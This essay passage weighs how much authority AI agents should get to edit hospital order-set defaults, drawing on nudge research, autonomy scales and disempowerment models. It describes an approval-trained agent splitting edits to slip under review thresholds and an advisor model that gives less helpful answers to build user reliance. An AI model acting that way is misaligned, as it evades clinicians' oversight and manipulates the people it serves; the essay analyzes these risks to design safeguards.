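### Letting the agent release its own edits

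The case for wide authority starts from the fact that every form has to present its options in some way. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein (2018) argues that objecting to nudging in general makes little sense because default rules are everywhere in law and daily life, and asks what it would even mean to forbid hospitals from using them. On this view, a hospital can only choose between a default that someone has reviewed recently and one that nobody has reviewed for years. Lord and colleagues conclude from the Memphis results that hospitals should review their default quantities periodically. Vanderbilt's experts struggle to do that for all their order sets, but an agent could do it every night.

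Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that this argument proves less than it seems to. Many old cities grew without a planner, and calling their streets "urban planning" wouldn't show that planning is inevitable. Likewise, every form has a layout, but nobody has to design that layout to steer people. Koralus accepts that people lack the attention to decide everything afresh, so some defaults have to stay. Each default then needs its own justification, as any other policy would.

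Hospital defaults steer people whether or not anyone intended it. The default of 20 in Memphis, for example, was only meant to save time. A defender of wide authority could cite this as support, but it is a reason to review defaults and doesn't justify letting an AI agent review them alone. Hardly anyone seems to defend unsupervised editing of clinical content. Even Uptegraft and colleagues, who proposed a record system that would redesign its own order sets, wanted a person to approve every clinical change.

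### A different default for each patient

A better argument for giving agents more authority is that they could fit the default to the patient. Chua and colleagues favor defaults that match what patients need after a particular operation, with clinicians free to prescribe more or less. An agent could also account for age, weight, kidney function and earlier prescriptions. *Variation by default*, a study of opioid prescriptions after cesarean sections in US military hospitals, found that clinicians relied mostly on three order sets, although professional guidelines recommend tailoring pain relief with each patient.

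The gain depends on how well the agent predicts. Suppose patients' needs vary with a standard deviation of 8 tablets. A single default set at the average will typically miss by 8. If the agent's predictions explain a share *R*² of the variation, the typical miss falls to

8 × √(1 − *R*²).

Explaining a quarter of the variation brings it down only to 6.9 tablets, and explaining half brings it down to 5.7.

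Fitted defaults are also harder to oversee. A committee can judge whether a default of 12 tablets is sensible, but a model that produces thousands of different defaults gives it no single number to judge. If the model suggests fewer tablets for one group of patients, that group may need fewer, or doctors may have undertreated its pain in the past. The model shapes orders for many patients, so the hospital should review every update to it the same way it reviews edits to order sets.

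When a default number looks tailored to the patient, asking the patient may seem unnecessary. *Variation by default* recommends that automated order sets support, rather than replace, the decisions doctors and patients make together.

### Letting the agent only propose

Under a proposal-only rule, the agent drafts each change and a person releases it. This fits Medicare's requirement that hospital staff approve order sets. It also keeps mistakes from spreading at the speed of software, and there is a person who can be asked why a change was made.

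But a person can release a change without having reviewed it. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day exercise in which 30 experts discussed the risks of AI agents. They argue that oversight takes more than a human nominally "in the loop". The responsible person needs the power to intervene, enough evidence to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and remedying problems. A hospital committee has the authority to act, but it lacks the evidence if it sees only the finished wording of an edit, and it lacks much of the power to intervene if nobody can quickly restore the old version.

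A hospital can add the missing safeguards, which are a provenance record, a tested way to roll back edits and a limit on how many edits the agent submits. These work only if the agent submits no more proposals than people can read. Beyond that point, the agent effectively decides, even though the hospital has signed approvals on file that make it look as if people did.

### Matching authority to risk

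Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that oversight should depend on what an agent can do. They grade autonomy in six levels, from an agent that does only what someone dictates to one that needs no oversight. They grade efficacy from 0 to 5, based on how much the agent can change and whether it acts in a simulation, in the physical world, or in a "mediated" environment, where it affects things only through people. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless an agent's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are limited and reliably aligned.

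On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale, an agent that edits hospital order sets works in a mediated environment. If its impact is intermediate, it scores 3, one level below an agent with the same impact in the physical world. The lower score makes sense when people interpret an agent's output before acting on it, but they often don't do that with a default. A hospital should probably treat an agent that can change preselected doses as if it acted directly in the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their scores initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could also count.

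The agent might replace retired drug codes on its own once tests show that no orders change. A single pharmacist might approve a new optional item, but only the full committee could change a preselected drug.

Grading assumes that someone can tell in advance which edits are harmless. Hershey's staff did not foresee the infection risk when they preselected a platelet count. An agent trained to get its edits released might also learn to split a large edit into small ones that each fall below the threshold. The hospital can guard against splitting by grading the total change since the last full review. Reversibility matters as much as reach, because the hospital will still misjudge some edits, and those mistakes are tolerable when their effects are easy to reverse.

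### Asking people to choose

A hospital can also leave the field blank. Sunstein suggests weighing the burden of making decisions against the harm from errors. A default is better when people would rather not choose and one option suits nearly everyone. If a default would be wrong for many people, it is better to require a choice. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein wanted to ask people about organ donation when they get a driver's license instead of presuming an answer. In Memphis, prescribers' preference for exactly 20 tablets fell by 65% once they had to enter a number themselves.

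*Variations in Influenza Vaccination by Clinic Appointment Time* (Kim, Day and colleagues, 2018) tested active choice at three University of Pennsylvania practices. Before the doctor came in, the record prompted a medical assistant to accept or cancel a flu vaccine order. The doctor then had to sign accepted orders. Vaccine orders rose by 9.5 percentage points relative to eight practices without the prompt. The three practices had volunteered, so they may already have been keener on vaccination.

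An earlier version had also prompted the doctors, who reported alert fatigue and confusion about who was supposed to respond. The prompt also didn't keep people from tiring or falling behind. Across all the practices, about 44% of patients with early morning appointments had a vaccine ordered, compared with 32% at 4 p.m., and this decline over the day continued after the prompt was introduced.

Small delays also add up. A doctor who signs 40 orders a day, each with three blank fields that take five seconds apiece, spends an extra ten minutes a day filling them in. And a forced choice may change nothing, as the San Francisco hospitals found when they first tried one for painkillers.

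Active choice is best kept for decisions where patients want different things and more data couldn't show which option is right for everyone. Even then, a hospital can make a conversation the default and leave the decision to the patient, as cancer clinics in Tennessee did when a nurse phoned referred patients to offer a visit.

Koralus wants AI to help in a similar way, by asking questions that help people reach their own judgment. For a pain prescription, the software might ask whether the patient has tablets left over at home. A busy doctor might well skip the question, but skipping it wouldn't cause anything to be prescribed.

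### Does it help to tell people?

In an article excerpted by The Living Library, Richard Thaler gives three principles for acceptable nudging. A nudge should be transparent and never misleading. People should be able to opt out easily, preferably with one click. There should also be good reason to believe the nudge will improve the welfare of the people it affects.

As worded, the welfare principle doesn't suit a hospital, because a default on an order form nudges the doctor but the patient takes the drug. A default that saved doctors time but gave patients too many pills could satisfy it. The principle has to refer to the patient, who usually can't see the form or change the default. Easy opt-out is also a weak test by itself. Doctors who saw Practice Fusion's opioid alert could pick any of nine treatments, but the alert was still a disguised sales effort.

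Transparency would have a drawback if it stopped defaults from working. Most experiments have found that nudges don't work better when they are hidden, although the philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that they "work best in the dark", according to *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024).

*Warning*, by Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to medicine. University alumni and newspaper readers completed a mock advance directive, a form that states which treatments a person would want when near death. Some forms preselected prolonging life, and others preselected keeping the patient comfortable. Among people who weren't told about the defaults beforehand, 46.9% chose comfort for specific treatments when the form preselected it, compared with 30.2% when the form preselected prolonging life. The gap was about 17 percentage points in this group and 10 among people who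 were told beforehand.

The people without a warning then learned about the defaults and filled in a new form with nothing preselected. This did not fully undo the defaults' effect, as an 11-point gap remained. On the general question of comfort or longer life, though, more than three quarters chose comfort whatever the form preselected, presumably because they already had a firm view.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications. On average, people followed disclosed nudges somewhat more than hidden ones, but this difference disappeared when the analysis included only studies that also had a group without any nudge. Almost nine tenths of the results concerned defaults, and nearly all the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

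Disclosure may strengthen a default by showing who recommends it. *Nudgeability* describes experiments in which preselected university courses attracted more students when the form named the university administration as the source. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) also reports that disclosing a default in advance increased compliance. But in one charity experiment that Michaelsen reviews, the share of people who donated fell from 62% to 50% once they knew about the default.

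Michaelsen doubts that the experiments can settle the matter, because many participants did not take in what they read. In several studies, only about half or fewer correctly answered a simple question about the disclosure. In another pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without being told about it, and almost 60% noticed it when told on the form. The defaults may have remained effective despite disclosure partly because so many people missed it.

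If disclosure doesn't weaken a good default, it probably won't weaken a bad one either. A label reading "An AI system set this number" would be accurate, but the hospital shouldn't count it as a safety measure. A more useful label would give the date and the evidence, such as how many tablets earlier patients took, so that a doctor with a reason to disagree could see what the number was based on.

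### Keeping the choice but losing the influence

Some writers worry that people could keep every formal choice and still have less and less effect on what happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes this argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function, which limits how badly they can treat people. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care about workers than one that depends on taxes on wages.

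If AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken. Organizations that insist on close human oversight lose out to competitors that don't. Losing influence in one area then causes losses in others, as when companies use the wealth they gain from AI to shape laws and public opinion. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be permanent and could end in human extinction.

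Hospital clinicians deliberately influence order sets, the preset groups of orders for common conditions, through committees and complaints. They also influence them through use, because a form that makes no sense causes problems until someone fixes it. If AI agents fill in the forms and other agents check them, people may never encounter those problems.

But the trials of order sets show only that people follow defaults, not that they lose the ability to change them. At Hershey, the hospital withdrew a default after clinicians objected to it. Competition hasn't forced every hospital to hurry, as Memorial Health's slow adoption of AI features shows. The larger argument also depends on losses in the economy, politics and culture reinforcing one another until nobody can reverse them. A study of platelet counts can't support any of those steps, and Kulveit and colleagues don't rely on such studies.

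Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies a smaller version of the problem mathematically. An AI advisor can only give advice, and a person either follows it or does what they would have done anyway. The share of behavior that follows the advice is called *ε*. It changes after each piece of advice according to

new *ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*),

where *η* is how much the advice builds reliance and *δ* is how fast reliance fades.

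Suppose training rewards the advisor for approval, and people who rely on it more approve more readily. The advisor can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's example, the less helpful answer lowers approval by 0.1 now but, if reliance starts at zero, adds 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, giving that answer in the first round gains about 0.097 over the remaining 14 rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost, so the best strategy is never to give it. In a 16-round session it gains about 0.102, so building reliance becomes worthwhile.

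Checking an AI advisor at launch can't limit how much control a person eventually loses, because the person's reliance on it grows afterwards. An externally imposed cap on reliance does limit how much the person loses of what they could once secure by their own choices. Resetting reliance often enough removes the advisor's incentive to build it. Neither the cap nor the resets undo what the advice has already changed.

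These results are proofs about a model, not observations of people, and they rest on strong assumptions. The advisor is assumed to be able to recommend anything the person might have done in each situation. A person who doesn't follow the advice is assumed to ignore what it says, so the model excludes a driver who infers from a suggested detour that there is traffic and then finds a third route.

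An ordinary default doesn't fit this model well. The number 12 is the same for every patient, so it can't match what each doctor would have chosen, and it can't be adjusted to build reliance. Defaults fitted to each patient come closer, especially if the developer trains the system on how often doctors accept them. An agent that sends a committee a stream of edits and learns from its approvals also comes closer. After twenty harmless edits, the committee might approve the twenty-first without reading it.

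The hospital would need to rotate its reviewers, because wiping the agent's memory wouldn't make the committee trust it less. To cap the agent's authority, the hospital could leave the default field blank on a random tenth of forms. Oberman notes that the guarantees cover one relationship, not a society, and that the people who enforce a cap may themselves rely on AI.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems exercise authority by shaping the options before anyone chooses. A system that defines medical need as predicted cost, or merit as a score, has already influenced which futures seem realistic. Ji contrasts "opting", in which a person faces a life-changing decision as their own, with "drifting", in which they enter a new future through inertia or procedure. AI can make drifting look like opting because the person still picks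 from a list.

The point about options applies directly to order sets and to menus like Practice Fusion's. But Ji is writing about rare, irreversible decisions that shape a life, such as choosing a career. A do-not-resuscitate order can be such a decision, though repeating a blood test isn't. In the trial at 11 hospitals, patients were more likely to leave with a do-not-resuscitate order when palliative care consultations were requested by default. Some of them may have drifted into it, one form after another. Others may have talked with a doctor about dying for the first time and made a decision they would otherwise never have faced. Ji's argument depends on the difference between these two groups, and the trial's results can't be used to separate them.

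### What the choice depends on

How much freedom an agent should have depends partly on how often its edits are bad. Suppose a good edit brings a benefit of *B* each month and a bad one does harm of *H*. Review delays every edit by *D* months and stops a share *c* of the bad ones, while a bad edit that goes live stays for *T* months. If review eventually lets all the good edits through, releasing edits without it does better only when the share of bad edits is below

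*BD* ÷ (*BD* + *cHT*).

The table shows this limit when review takes six months and stops half of the bad edits.

| Harm of a bad edit, compared with the benefit of a good one | Hospital finds bad edits in 2 months | Hospital finds bad edits in 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 86% | 33% |
| 10 times | 38% | 5% |
| 100 times | 6% | 0.5% |

No single rule suits every default, which favors giving agents more authority where the risk is lower. An agent that edits a hospital's low-risk defaults can make many mistakes and still do more good than a slow committee, provided the hospital counts orders and finds bad edits quickly. If a default could badly injure someone, even a very accurate agent's edits need review.

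Nobody seems to have measured how often AI edits to live order sets are harmful, or how that compares with edits by people. Vanderbilt's physicians judged most of their system's suggestions not useful, but those suggestions weren't necessarily harmful. People also make many mistakes, including many alerts that never worked properly.

The quality of review matters just as much. If a committee catches none of the bad edits, *c* is zero and review only causes delay. If it catches a third of them, as the physicians did with Biro's faulty drafts, review is still worthwhile for dangerous edits but not for many others. A hospital that wants to keep people in charge has to find out whether its reviewers catch bad edits.

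How much authority an agent should have also depends on how many hospitals use the same model, because if they all make the same mistake, none of them looks unusual. Koralus similarly worries that large-scale steering by AI will interfere with how people learn by trying different things. Researchers could learn from opioid defaults because hospitals had set them differently. If one model had set them all to 12, it would have been much harder to find out whether patients needed only 8.
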